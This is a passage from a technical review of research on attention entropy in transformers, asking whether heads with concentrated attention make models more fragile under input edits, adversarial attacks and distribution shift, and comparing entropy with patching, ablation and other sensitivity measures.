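The versions performed almost equally well on familiar text but often differed much more on unfamiliar text. The model with only sigmoid heads was the best of the five on eight domains, mostly long or technical ones, and the worst on six, mostly short and informal ones. Using one kind of attention throughout was riskier than mixing them, since the worst model in 13 of the 15 domains was one of the two unmixed ones.

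Kang and colleagues also measured entropy, after rescaling the sigmoid weights in each row to sum to one. As the number of sigmoid heads per layer rose from 3 to 6, 9 and 12, their average entropy fell by 0.05, 0.11 and then 0.36. The largest fall, at 12 heads, came with better predictions on scientific papers and worse ones on tweets. Lower entropy therefore did not consistently come with worse performance under distribution shift, although these models differed in more than their entropy.

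The researchers averaged entropy over all 15 unfamiliar domains and reported no figure for OpenWebText, so their results don't show how a head's entropy responds to a new domain. Rescaling also hides whether a sigmoid head is active, because a row of tiny weights looks the same as a row of large ones with the same proportions. A better test would measure each softmax head's entropy on familiar and unfamiliar text, and check whether the heads that started with low entropy contributed most to the extra errors.

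The training data can also change partway through training. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* follows a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters that trained for 17,600 steps on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and then for another 8,000 steps on OpenWebText. The same five heads, and no others, met the paper's stricter threshold for induction heads at the end of both stages. Their preference for the matching token stayed roughly constant throughout the second stage. The number of heads that attended mainly to the first token was also the same at the end of both stages, at 29 of 144 (20.1%).

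This is good evidence that these functions can survive a small change in training data. Both collections consist of English web text, and the model was already well trained before the second stage, which covered only about half a billion tokens. The paper notes that a move to code, other languages or scientific text might have had a larger effect.

The heads did not necessarily concentrate their attention, since a head could meet even the stricter threshold, a selectivity of 50, with a weight of only about 0.2 in a text of 256 tokens. The induction test also uses artificial sequences of random tokens, so it shows what a head can do when there is a pattern to copy, but not how it distributes attention over an unfamiliar kind of document. A head can keep its function and still behave very differently when the text changes, like the head in Llama 2-7B that was active on computer code and dormant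 on Wikipedia.

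## Training that changes attention entropy, and its effect on robustness

If concentrated attention makes a model fragile, spreading the attention out should make it more robust. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists two defences of this kind. One divides the logits by a temperature above 1 to make the attention weights respond less to small changes in queries and keys. The other penalises low entropy during training. However, the two-token example showed that a higher temperature can strengthen that response when the leading token's logit is much larger than the other's.

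Experiments that deliberately change attention entropy are better evidence about its effect on robustness than correlations are, but they never change entropy alone. They have to change the logits or the attention function, and the model's accuracy often changes too.

### A penalty on sensitivity

Yudin and colleagues turned their bound on the softmax Jacobian into a training penalty called JaSMin. Its plain form takes the logarithm of the largest value of g₁ = p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) among the rows of each head, then sums these logarithms over all heads and layers. Training minimises the usual loss plus λ times this sum. If g₁ is at most 0.09, for example, the top weight p₁ must be either below 0.1 or above 0.9. The plain penalty therefore pushes each row towards either an even spread or a single token.

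The ratio form replaces g₁ with g₁/gₖ, where gₖ applies the same formula to the k-th and (k + 1)-th largest weights. This ratio is close to 1 when the k largest weights are equal, so the penalty favours an even spread over at least k tokens. The table shows both penalties (lower is better) for some rows over 100 tokens, with k = 10.

| Attention row | Entropy (nats) | Plain penalty | Ratio penalty |
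|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all 100 tokens | 4.61 | −4.6 | 0.0 |
| Even over 10 tokens | 2.30 | −2.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.45 on each of two tokens, the rest even | 1.41 | −0.8 | 6.1 |
| 0.99 on one token, the rest even | 0.10 | −4.6 | 4.6 |

The plain penalty gives the most diffuse row and the most concentrated row exactly the same score.

Yudin and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They then attacked the models by changing pixel values by at most 2 or 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. FGSM takes one step in the direction that most increases the model's error, PGD takes several smaller steps (four in these tests), and AutoAttack combines several stronger attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the CIFAR-100 figures are averages over three runs.

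| Training | Clean | FGSM 2/255 | FGSM 4/255 | PGD 2/255 | PGD 4/255 | AutoAttack 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 91.1 | 46.6 | 39.9 | 27.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, plain penalty, λ = 0.01 | 88.8 | 48.3 | 41.4 | 32.6 | 18.9 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ratio penalty, k = 10, λ = 0.001 | 91.1 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 30.3 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 98.0 | 70.1 | 55.5 | 45.0 | 15.1 | 6.9 |
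| Imagenette, ratio penalty, k = 30, λ = 0.01 | 97.1 | 68.7 | 54.9 | 48.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
| Imagenette, ratio penalty, k = 70, λ = 0.01 | 96.4 | 66.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 | 18.6 | 12.0 |

On CIFAR-100, the plain penalty raised accuracy under the stronger PGD attack from 13.1% to 18.9% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.2 points. On Imagenette, both versions of the ratio penalty gave higher accuracy than ordinary training under PGD and AutoAttack but lower accuracy under FGSM. Their lower clean accuracy probably explains some of the loss under FGSM.

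The CIFAR-100 result counts against a simple rule that higher entropy means more robustness. A head can satisfy the plain penalty by concentrating its attention almost completely, yet the penalty made the model harder to attack. Most rows may have become more even instead, since the accuracy figures don't show which way they moved. But if that explained the gain, a stronger push towards even attention should have helped at least as much, and it did not. In a separate set of runs with λ = 0.01, accuracy under the stronger PGD attack was 19.1% with the plain penalty, 18.3% with the ratio penalty at k = 10, and 14.4% at k = 30, compared with 12.9% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the k = 30 version scored 14.7%, below the 19.7% for ordinary training.

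A weaker push towards even attention did improve robustness. With λ = 0.001 and k = 10, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same attack rose to 26.4%, the best of those runs, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. So the results don't support concentrating attention either. They suggest that the strength of the penalty matters at least as much as whether it raises or lowers entropy.

Smaller query and key weights are another possible explanation, because they shrink both the logits and their response to an edit. The comparison with Specformer, which penalises the spectral norms of the query, key and value matrices, gives some evidence against this. With equal penalties on all three matrices, Specformer scored 12.6% on CIFAR-100 under the stronger PGD attack, slightly below ordinary training. JaSMin also clearly reduced the spectral norm of the Jacobian for almost the whole model, while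 Specformer hardly changed the average norm. The shape of the attention rows therefore seems to matter separately from the size of the weights.

These attacks follow gradients, and a penalty that makes the attention weights respond less to small changes also weakens those gradients, so a model can look more robust than it is. The gains under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients, make it less likely that this effect explains all of the improvement. JaSMin has been tested only on images, and the ratio penalty does not work directly in a model that generates text from left to right. In such a model, the first k − 1 tokens have fewer than k tokens to attend to, so gₖ is zero and the penalty has no upper limit.

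### Rewarding broad attention in a hate-speech classifier

*Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) penalised low attention entropy to stop a classifier from relying on single words. A hate-speech detector may learn that words such as "Muslim" or "woman" often occur in abusive posts, and then flag a harmless sentence such as "As a Muslim woman, I agree". Replacing one identity word with another can then change the verdict, which is a form of sensitivity to input.

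Their method, EAR, adds a term to the classification loss:

L = L_C − α(H₁ + … + H₁₂),

where L_C is the ordinary loss, H₁ to H₁₂ are the average attention entropies of BERT's twelve layers, and α is 0.01. Minimising L rewards broad attention. If the token "girl" attends mostly to itself, its representation changes little from one sentence to another, and the classifier can learn to react to the word alone. Broader attention mixes in the surrounding words, so "girl" in a friendly sentence can end up with a different representation from "girl" in an abusive one.

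Attanasio and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on about 4,000 to 5,000 posts from each of three collections: English misogyny, Italian misogyny, and English hate speech against various groups. They measured bias on artificial sentences made by inserting identity words into templates such as "I hate all ___" and "I love all ___". The bias score below is the percentage probability that the classifier ranks a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one containing the same identity word, averaged over the words. Random ranking would score 50. The F1 score combines precision and recall on real test posts. All figures are averages over ten runs.

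| Collection | Bias score, BERT | Bias score, with EAR | F1, BERT | F1, with EAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English misogyny | 71.0 | 80.1 | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| Italian misogyny | 47.3 | 48.6 | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| English hate speech | 69.4 | 74.3 | 64.7 | 83.1 |

The clearest success is in detecting English misogyny, where bias fell considerably and F1 rose slightly. In Italian, both classifiers scored below chance on the artificial sentences. The large F1 gain on the third collection is less impressive because 88% of its posts are hateful, so labelling every post as hateful would give an F1 of 82.8.

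EAR does not need a list of identity words, unlike a competing method that lowers the importance of the words on its list. That method's bias score on English misogyny data dropped from 78.1 to 68.6 when "woman" and "women" were left off the list.

Attanasio and colleagues also used entropy to find the words that an ordinary fine-tuned BERT relied on too much. The words with the lowest average entropy included "girls", "stupid", "shut" and many slurs, and several of these words appeared almost only in hateful posts. This is some evidence that low entropy can accompany over-reliance on a word.

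It is harder to tell whether higher entropy caused the improvement. EAR averages the attention weights over all heads in a layer before computing entropy, so the result can be high even if each head concentrates on a single token, as long as the tokens differ. It also applies a second softmax to these averages, which makes them almost even regardless of the heads' weights. In a 20-token sentence, a row with all its weight on one token has an entropy of 2.95 nats after this step, compared with 3.00 for an even row. EAR's total contribution to the loss can then vary by only about 0.005, whereas the ordinary loss for a coin-flip guess is 0.69.

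The training schedules also differed. The default was up to 30 epochs with early stopping on validation loss, while the reported EAR models trained for 20 epochs without it. A better test would use the same schedule for both and measure the entropy of individual heads before and after.

Narrowing attention can also improve robustness. *Differentiable Entropy Regularization* (2025) trains a vision transformer with a penalty that reduces the number of tokens each query attends to, and reports better accuracy on corrupted images and under domain shift. Attending to fewer tokens limits a row's entropy, so this penalty has the opposite effect to EAR. The paper proposes that robustness improves because the remaining attention falls on objects rather than background texture. With 75% of the attention removed, the overlap between the remaining attention and the objects was 0.73 on a scale from 0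 to 1, compared with 0.41 for a standard sparsity penalty. For images like these, robustness may depend more on which patches a head attends to than on how many.

### Changing the temperature

Temperature is the most direct way to change entropy, and researchers can adjust it without retraining the model. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) used it to defend against adversarial patches. These patches drew the attention of DeiT, a vision transformer, which paid less attention to naturally corrupted patches that covered the main object. Temperatures above 1 made DeiT more robust to adversarial patches and rarely lowered clean accuracy. The improvement was tiny for Swin, which limits attention to local windows and was already much harder to attack in this way.

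Raising the softmax temperature can limit how much attention an adversarial patch captures. If the patch's logit is 8 higher than that of each of 196 other tokens, the patch receives 0.94 of the attention weight at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the lead is effectively 4, and the patch receives only 0.22. An attacker who can double the lead cancels this effect. The defence is useful even if the head attends broadly on clean images, so its success is weak evidence about whether heads with concentrated attention on clean images are more fragile.

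Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, show that the best temperature depends on the kind of shift. They study in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Their task is linear regression, and they use a simplified softmax that still makes the weights sum to one. The expected error at temperature τ then has the form

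a/τ² − b/τ + c,

where a, b and c depend on the trained weights and the test data. If a and b are positive, the error is lowest at τ = 2a/b.

Noise in the example answers increases a but not b, so the best temperature is higher when the examples are noisier. A higher temperature makes attention more even, and averaging over more examples cancels more of the noise. The best temperature also depends on the scale of the inputs. If the inputs have zero mean and there is no noise, doubling their variance multiplies a by eight and b by four, so the best temperature doubles. Halving the variance halves it. The logits change by the same factor, so adjusting the temperature only cancels the change in their size. Demir and Doğan also report that adjusting the temperature improved GPT-2 and Llama2-7B on question answering when the examples in the prompt were noisy.

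In a related setting, more even attention did not help. Naim, Bolte and Asher (*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, 2025) trained small transformers to infer a polynomial from example points and predict its value at a new point. The coefficients were between −1 and 1 in training, and up to σ times larger in the tests. Polynomial regression solves these problems exactly at any σ, but the transformers' errors grew very large.

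Naim and colleagues suspected that attention was concentrating on too few examples. When the new point came from a range nine times wider than in training, the first layer's effective number of tokens (one divided by the sum of squared attention weights) fell to about 1.8. They then flattened the attention, either after training or throughout it, and tried other attention functions. The table gives the mean squared error for polynomials of degree 1.

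| Attention | σ = 1 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.1 |
| Temperature 2, after training | 0.0002 | 4.20 | 30.0 |
| Temperature 20, after training | 0.15 | 7.33 | 37.3 |
| Temperature 1,000,000, after training | 0.27 | 8.93 | 40.8 |
| Higher temperature throughout training | 0.000007 | 4.81 | 30.4 |
| Linear attention throughout training | 0.000009 | 3.47 | 29.7 |
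| Sparsemax throughout training | 0.0001 | 4.57 | 32.9 |

At the highest temperature, attention is almost even but the errors are the worst in the table, so spreading attention out was not enough to restore accuracy. Sparsemax, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero, did not help either.

This result is limited evidence that concentrated attention caused the errors. Naim and colleagues saw attention concentrate when they moved the new point outside the training range, but they tested the remedies by enlarging the coefficients, so attention may not have been the main problem in those tests. They also found that the model's final normalisation layer limits the size of its predictions, which would cause errors whatever the attention weights were. A model trained at a higher temperature can also learn larger query and key weights that cancel the temperature's effect.

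### Differential and sigmoid attention

Differential attention computes two softmax rows, A₁ and A₂, and uses A₁ − λA₂ as the weights. The subtraction is meant to cancel the attention both rows place on irrelevant tokens and so sharpen the focus on relevant ones. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* that the subtraction can make a model easier to attack. In vision transformers with a single attention layer, attacks changed the model's predictions more often with differential attention than with ordinary attention.

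They explain that the two rows often change in opposite directions when the input changes. If both rows change by the same amount and λ is 0.8, the difference changes 1.8 times as much as one row when they move in exactly opposite directions, but only 0.2 times as much when they move in exactly the same direction. This amplification comes from the subtraction and does not occur in an ordinary softmax head, however concentrated its attention is.

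They also varied the starting value of λ, which training then adjusts. Attack success below is the share of CIFAR-10 predictions that changed when an attack altered pixel values by at most 1/255.

| Starting value of λ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 41% | 68% | 85% | 75% | 50% | 42% |

Vulnerability rose and then fell as the subtraction became stronger, while clean accuracy stayed between 85% and 87% in the three settings with reported figures. With enough layers, the differential models were more robust than ordinary ones to changes of 1/255, apparently because each layer cancels some of the noise that both rows share. This advantage disappeared at 4/255.

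The standard definition of entropy doesn't apply to differential attention, because it requires the logarithm of each attention weight and some of the weights are negative. *Integral Transformer* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) found that 41% of differential attention's weights on the opening marker were negative. The experiments show that sharper attention can come with greater fragility, but not that low entropy caused it.

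Sigmoid attention is a simpler way to change how the weights respond, since the slope of each weight is never more than 0.25. Sadashivaiah, Dasoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Better Models, Faster Training*, compared it with softmax attention in models of gene activity in single cells. They made one test deliberately harsh, training models with 160 million parameters on sequences of about 8,000 gene tokens, with no limit on gradient size. The softmax model's gradients grew ten-thousandfold and its training diverged, while the sigmoid model remained stable.

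That evidence concerns training, not altered inputs. The limit on the slope does not guarantee robustness, because it applies to changes in the logits, and large token vectors can turn a small input change into a large logit change. For tokens at 0, t and −t, the response of sigmoid attention to a change in the token at 0 grows with t², much as it does with softmax. The closest test on unfamiliar text is still the comparison by Kang and colleagues, in which sigmoid attention helped on scientific papers and hurt on tweets.

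### What robustness training does to entropy

If models usually became robust through higher attention entropy, training for robustness should tend to raise it. Gao and colleagues compared an original vision transformer with versions fine-tuned to cope with blur or noise. Fine-tuning for blur reduced the difference in entropy between clean and blurred images, and they suggest that it may help the model focus on more specific patches. Fine-tuning for noise had a visible effect in roughly the second to fifth layers but little in the later ones. The blur result is hard to interpret because they read the sign of the entropy difference inconsistently, but neither result clearly shows that robustness training spreads attention out.

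In experiments by Mehrpanah and colleagues, training on adversarial images made the last layer's attention map harder to disturb but hardly changed average entropy, so the improvement must have come from something other than a general increase in entropy. Entropy had little room to rise because attention was already almost even in the ordinary model.

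## How entropy compares with other measures of a head's sensitivity

Attention entropy is calculated from a head's attention weights in a single run of the model on unaltered text, so using it to measure sensitivity means predicting how the head would respond to a change. Other methods change the text or interfere with the head and measure the response directly.

The table shows how many times GPT-2 has to process a text to score all 144 heads with each measure. C is the model's prediction error on clean text, D is its error on damaged text, and P is its error on damaged text after a researcher restores one head's clean output.

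| Measure | Formula | Runs per text |
|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) | 1 |
| Bound on the softmax Jacobian | p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) | 1 |
| Change in the attention row | half the sum of the absolute changes in the weights | 2 |
| Effect of ablation | error without the head, minus C | 145 |
| Patching recovery | 100 × (D − P) / (D − C) | 146 |

Even 145 runs take little time on a small model. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated every head in GPT-2 on several hundred short examples, and the whole set of experiments took 199 seconds on an ordinary processor. Running time matters more for models with thousands of heads and for long texts.

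The Jacobian bound takes no more compute than entropy and better identifies rows in which two tokens split most of the attention weight about evenly, but it applies only to small changes in the logits.

### Changes in the attention row

Comparing a head's attention rows before and after an edit requires matching tokens, which typos often prevent.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, suggest comparing longer stretches of text instead. They divide the source and the model's output into segments, such as clauses. For each output segment, they add up the attention that its tokens give to each source segment and divide by the number of tokens. This produces one coarse row, C, for clean text and another, C′, for damaged text. Their measure of reallocation is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two:

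JS(C, C′) = ½ KL(C ‖ M) + ½ KL(C′ ‖ M),

where M is the average of the two rows and KL(C ‖ M) is the sum of Cᵥ ln(Cᵥ/Mᵥ) over the source segments. The result is 0 if the rows are identical and 0.69 if they have no segment in common.

If v̄ᵥ is the average value vector in source segment v, the change in the head's output is approximately

Σᵥ (C′ᵥ − Cᵥ)v̄ᵥ + Σᵥ C′ᵥ(v̄′ᵥ − v̄ᵥ).

This applies the earlier split between the attention-weight and value pathways to segments. The reallocation score does not measure movement of attention within a segment. If a head moves 0.9 of its weight from one number to another in the same clause, the attention row changes by 0.9 but the score stays at 0.

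Li and colleagues use reallocation to motivate a training method but don't measure it in their experiments. They fine-tuned summarisation models with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model, and penalised both large updates to the query and key matrices and changes in the output's meaning. On paraphrased news articles, a standard measure of summary quality changed by 0.6%, compared with 1.8% for an earlier method, SMART, but the summaries drifted slightly further in meaning (0.447 against 0.418). These results don't show whether attention moved less.

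### When moving attention changes the answer

A large shift in attention may have little effect on the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained text classifiers and question-answering models with one attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text in both directions. They shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times while keeping everything else fixed. In many cases the prediction hardly changed, even when one word had received a large share of the weight. For one negative film review, the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006. Detecting diabetes in hospital notes was an exception. A few words strongly indicated the diagnosis, and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

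Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM is responsible, because it mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector before the attention layer. In a simpler model without this mixing, attention agreed much better with a gradient-based measure of each word's importance. For negative film reviews, the correlation was 0.65, against 0.37 for the BiLSTM. The later layers of a transformer also receive mixed vectors, so a head there could switch to attending to very different positions and still collect similar information.

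Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that shuffling creates attention weights the model might never produce. They managed to train complete models to make the same predictions with different attention, but the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search. They also found that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. For example, a news topic classifier scored 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with uniform ones.

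Both objections apply to measuring sensitivity. A fair test should use attention shifts caused by real edits to the input, and a task where the heads affect performance. Even then, a change in a row of attention weights is evidence about the head's attention, and the effect on the answer needs to be measured separately.

### Patching a head's output

Patching measures how much a head's output affects the model's error. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, replacing 30% of tokens raised GPT-2's error from 3.9 to 8.6. If restoring one head's clean output lowered the error to 8.1, that head would have a recovery score of about 11%, the share of the increase it removed.

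Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting clean output into a damaged run tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the model's behaviour, while putting damaged output into a clean run tests whether the clean output was necessary. The second direction is closer to the fragility conjecture because everything else in the model starts out clean, so any new error comes from the damage this one head passed on.

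Patching, which restores a head's clean output, and ablation, which removes the head, can produce different estimates of a head's importance. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, patching the three heads on the multiplication task had similar peak effects of 0.23, 0.20 and 0.23 standard deviations. Ablation had a peak effect of 0.076 for one head but only about 0.015 for the other two. That head's ablation effect was largest in layer 0, while its patching effect was largest in layer 6. Its entropy was also lowest in layer 6, matching the peak in patching, but would have been a poor guide to where ablation had the largest effect.

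Recovery can even be negative. On a second task, restoring one head's clean output in a late layer moved the prediction further from the clean answer, by 25.5% of the original gap. The damaged run had apparently diverged so much by that layer that the clean output no longer fitted the rest of the computation.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of output measure and the method of corrupting the text could change which components appear to matter. It recommends replacing tokens with similar ones, partly because other kinds of corruption may make the model behave abnormally.

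### Removing heads and counting changed answers

Ablation does not require damaged text. In their August 2026 study of attention-path fragility, Kim and colleagues switched off random sets of heads in a layer about 60% of the way through the model. They switched the heads off after they had computed their attention, which removed the heads' contributions without changing that layer's attention rows.

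From the forty resulting predictions, they calculated

MI = H(p̄) − average of H(pₛ),

where pₛ is the next-token distribution under mask s, p̄ is the average distribution and H is entropy over the vocabulary. This is the mutual information between the choice of mask and the next token. Suppose the candidates are "garden" and "bedroom". If every masked model gives each word a probability of 0.5, MI is 0, because the models agree that the answer is uncertain. If half the models are certain of "garden" and the other half are certain of "bedroom", MI is 0.69. The average distribution is the same in both cases.

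Kim and colleagues also estimated how critical each head was for a given token by comparing how far predictions strayed from the average with the head off and on. They then removed the most critical heads for the 200 tokens with the highest MI in each dataset. The table shows how often this changed the predicted token. For the 200 tokens with the lowest MI, the predicted token changed at most 1% of the time.

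| Dataset | One head removed | Two heads | Eight heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 16% | 33% | 43% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 14% | 19% | 25% |
| BabiQA (questions about a short story) | 25% | 32% | 42% |
| TriviaQA (questions answered from memory) | 22% | 35% | 63% |

So some predictions depend on a few heads. But part of the contrast follows from the definition of MI, which measures how much predictions change when heads are turned off. Predictions for high-MI tokens also tend to be uncertain, so a small change is enough to alter the top candidate.

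Fragility correlates strongly with single-pass entropy, which is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution in one normal run, not attention entropy. On CoQA, their rank correlation was about 0.9. To test whether fragility added information, Kim and colleagues took the more confident half of a model's answers and discarded half of those, either the most fragile or those with the highest single-pass entropy. Their fragility score gave less weight to disagreements between words with similar meanings.

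| Dataset | Errors among confident answers | After discarding by fragility | After discarding by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

Fragility was the better filter only for confident answers, and only when the answer was in the passage. Adding fragility to a selector that already used confidence and entropy did not change its overall performance.

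The method takes about 16 times the computation of scoring an answer once. It can also fail on a model with a lot of redundancy. For Llama-2-7B on BabiQA, switching heads off barely affected the predictions, so right and wrong answers had the same very low MI.

The main limitation for the fragility conjecture is that removing a head is different from editing its input. An essential head may respond very little to a typo. Researchers could still compare the per-token estimates of how critical each head is with the entropy of the same head's attention rows.

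### Sensitivity of the whole model

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, measure how easily changing one token alters the whole model's prediction, rather than the sensitivity of individual heads. They change each token in turn and define sensitivity as the proportion of these changes that alter the predicted class. With real images and text, they add random noise to one image patch or one token's vector instead of swapping in a random token, which could be very unlike the original.

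| Data | Other architectures | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.083 to 0.367 | 0.001 to 0.005 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.034 | 0.019 |
| MRPC sentence pairs | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| QQP question pairs | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The comparison models were mostly convolutional networks for images, and LSTMs for text. Transformers were less sensitive in every case, and on CIFAR-10 they were also more robust to most kinds of image corruption. Noise strength varied between datasets, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

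Replacing softmax with ReLU in the text transformer's attention lowered sensitivity further, from 0.002 to 0.001 on MRPC and from 0.03 to 0.02 on QQP. As a possible explanation, Vasudeva and colleagues suggest that softmax may encourage sparse attention, which would make a model more sensitive to particular tokens. This agrees with the fragility conjecture, but the replacement changes every head at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any single head.

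Their experiment with artificial data shows that attending to only a few tokens can also be more robust. Each input offered two clues to its label: a special token that appeared three times, and a 3–2 majority among five common tokens. Here they did replace tokens at random. A model that relied on the majority would change its answer after 29% of replacements, while one that relied on the special token would never change it, because two copies would always remain. A one-layer transformer learned to put most of its attention on the special token. When this token appeared only once and the majority was 12–5, the transformer attended mostly to the common tokens. Its robustness depended on how many copies of the evidence it could lose rather than on how few tokens it attended to.

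This measure needs one run for the original input and one for each token, and produces a single number for the whole model. It is closer to what a user would notice than any score for an individual head, but it can't show which heads are responsible for the model's sensitivity.

### A direct test of the conjecture

The following design would test whether concentrated heads are more fragile:

1. **Measure clean entropy.** On one set of texts, calculate each head's normalised entropy with and without the attention sink, and record the weight on the sink.
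2. **Edit a second set of texts.** Replace one token at random, replace one with a similar token, or shuffle a short stretch. All three can keep the number of tokens fixed. Adjust the severity so that each kind of edit raises the model's error by the same average amount.
3. **Record the weight on each edited token.** The same edit will hit the favourite token of some heads and a token that others ignore, so one damaged run provides both cases.
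4. **Measure the head's reaction.** Record the change in its attention row and the change in its output, both in absolute terms and relative to the output's normal size.
5. **Measure the effect on the model.** Put the head's damaged output into a clean run, then its clean output into the damaged run, and record the probability of the correct next token each time.
6. **Repeat the test.** Fix the analysis on some models and edits, then apply it unchanged to others.

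Step 4 needs both the absolute and the relative change in a head's output because the relative change alone can be misleading for idle heads. If a head's output has length 0.1 and an edit changes it by 0.1, the relative change is 100%, but the effect on the rest of the model may be negligible. Step 5 uses probabilities because accuracy can hide an effect. Huang found that GPT-2 got 0% of arithmetic questions and 99.5% of simple copying tasks right. Accuracy on arithmetic therefore could not fall, and accuracy on copying could stay high even if the probability of the correct answer fell a lot.

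The intervention also has to come before the layer's output matrix, which mixes the heads together. Huang found existing code that zeroed part of the layer's output after this mixing. Its scores barely correlated with those from the correct method (0.06), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

The analysis should compare heads in the same layer and control for logit size, output size, the weight on the sink and scores for the known head types. Chan and colleagues used a suitable method for their copying scores. They converted the scores to ranks, removed the part predictable from layer and matrix size, and correlated what was left.

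The size of the logits and the weight on the attention sink partly determine entropy, so controlling for them may remove part of the effect the conjecture describes. The researcher should therefore report the correlation without these controls, to show whether entropy predicts sensitivity in practice, and with them, to show whether entropy adds anything to the other measurements.

The conjecture would gain strong support if heads with lower entropy on the unedited input changed their outputs more and passed more damage to the rest of the model, under every kind of edit and in models that were not used to design the analysis. If this happened only when the edit changed the token a head attends to most, it would support a narrower claim about reliance on single tokens. If the relationship disappeared with the controls in place, low entropy would be a marker for something else, such as large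 logits.

A precisely estimated correlation that was close to zero, or in the opposite direction, would refute the conjecture as a general rule. With about 20 control variables, GPT-2's 144 heads give a margin of error of roughly ±0.18, so a measured correlation of zero would not rule out a modest effect. The 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B would reduce the margin to about ±0.06. The true uncertainty is larger in both cases because heads in the same model influence one another.

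Testing one head at a time could also miss a group of fragile heads that compensate for one another. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) addresses this by suppressing a growing set of heads, adding at each step the head that causes the largest further loss. A similar procedure could insert the damaged outputs of several low-entropy heads together and compare the effect with that of random sets of the same size from the same layers. Huang used matched sets like these as a control. The five heads chosen on one half of the copying examples reduced the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 on the other half, compared with an average of 0.05 for the matched sets.

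Even a clear correlation would not show whether concentration causes fragility. An experiment could test this by sharpening or flattening one head's attention in the trained model and repeating the same input edits.

### Entropy as a first screen and a training monitor

Using entropy to choose which heads to patch can reduce the number of runs such experiments need. Patching all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time takes 1,026 runs per text, while patching the 50 heads with the lowest entropy and 50 random ones takes 102. The random heads are essential for estimating how many sensitive heads the entropy screen misses.

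Entropy may miss a lot. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), found a head whose importance only ablation revealed. Entropy and five other measures, including the size of the head's output, did not detect it. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model of gene activity. The researchers ranked heads by how well their attention matched known links between genes. Forcing the five or ten best heads to attend evenly had no effect on predictions, whereas removing 20 random heads made predictions slightly but significantly worse. The ranking did not use entropy, but the result shows that choosing heads by their attention patterns alone can be misleading.

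During training, entropy is useful mainly as a warning sign. Logging it for each head on a fixed set of texts takes little extra work, and its changes over time are more informative than its level. A head that has steadily given 95% of its weight to the opening marker is probably no cause for concern. If another head's entropy quickly falls from 3 nats to almost 0 while its logits grow rapidly, that is a reason to check the gradients and consider lowering the learning rate.
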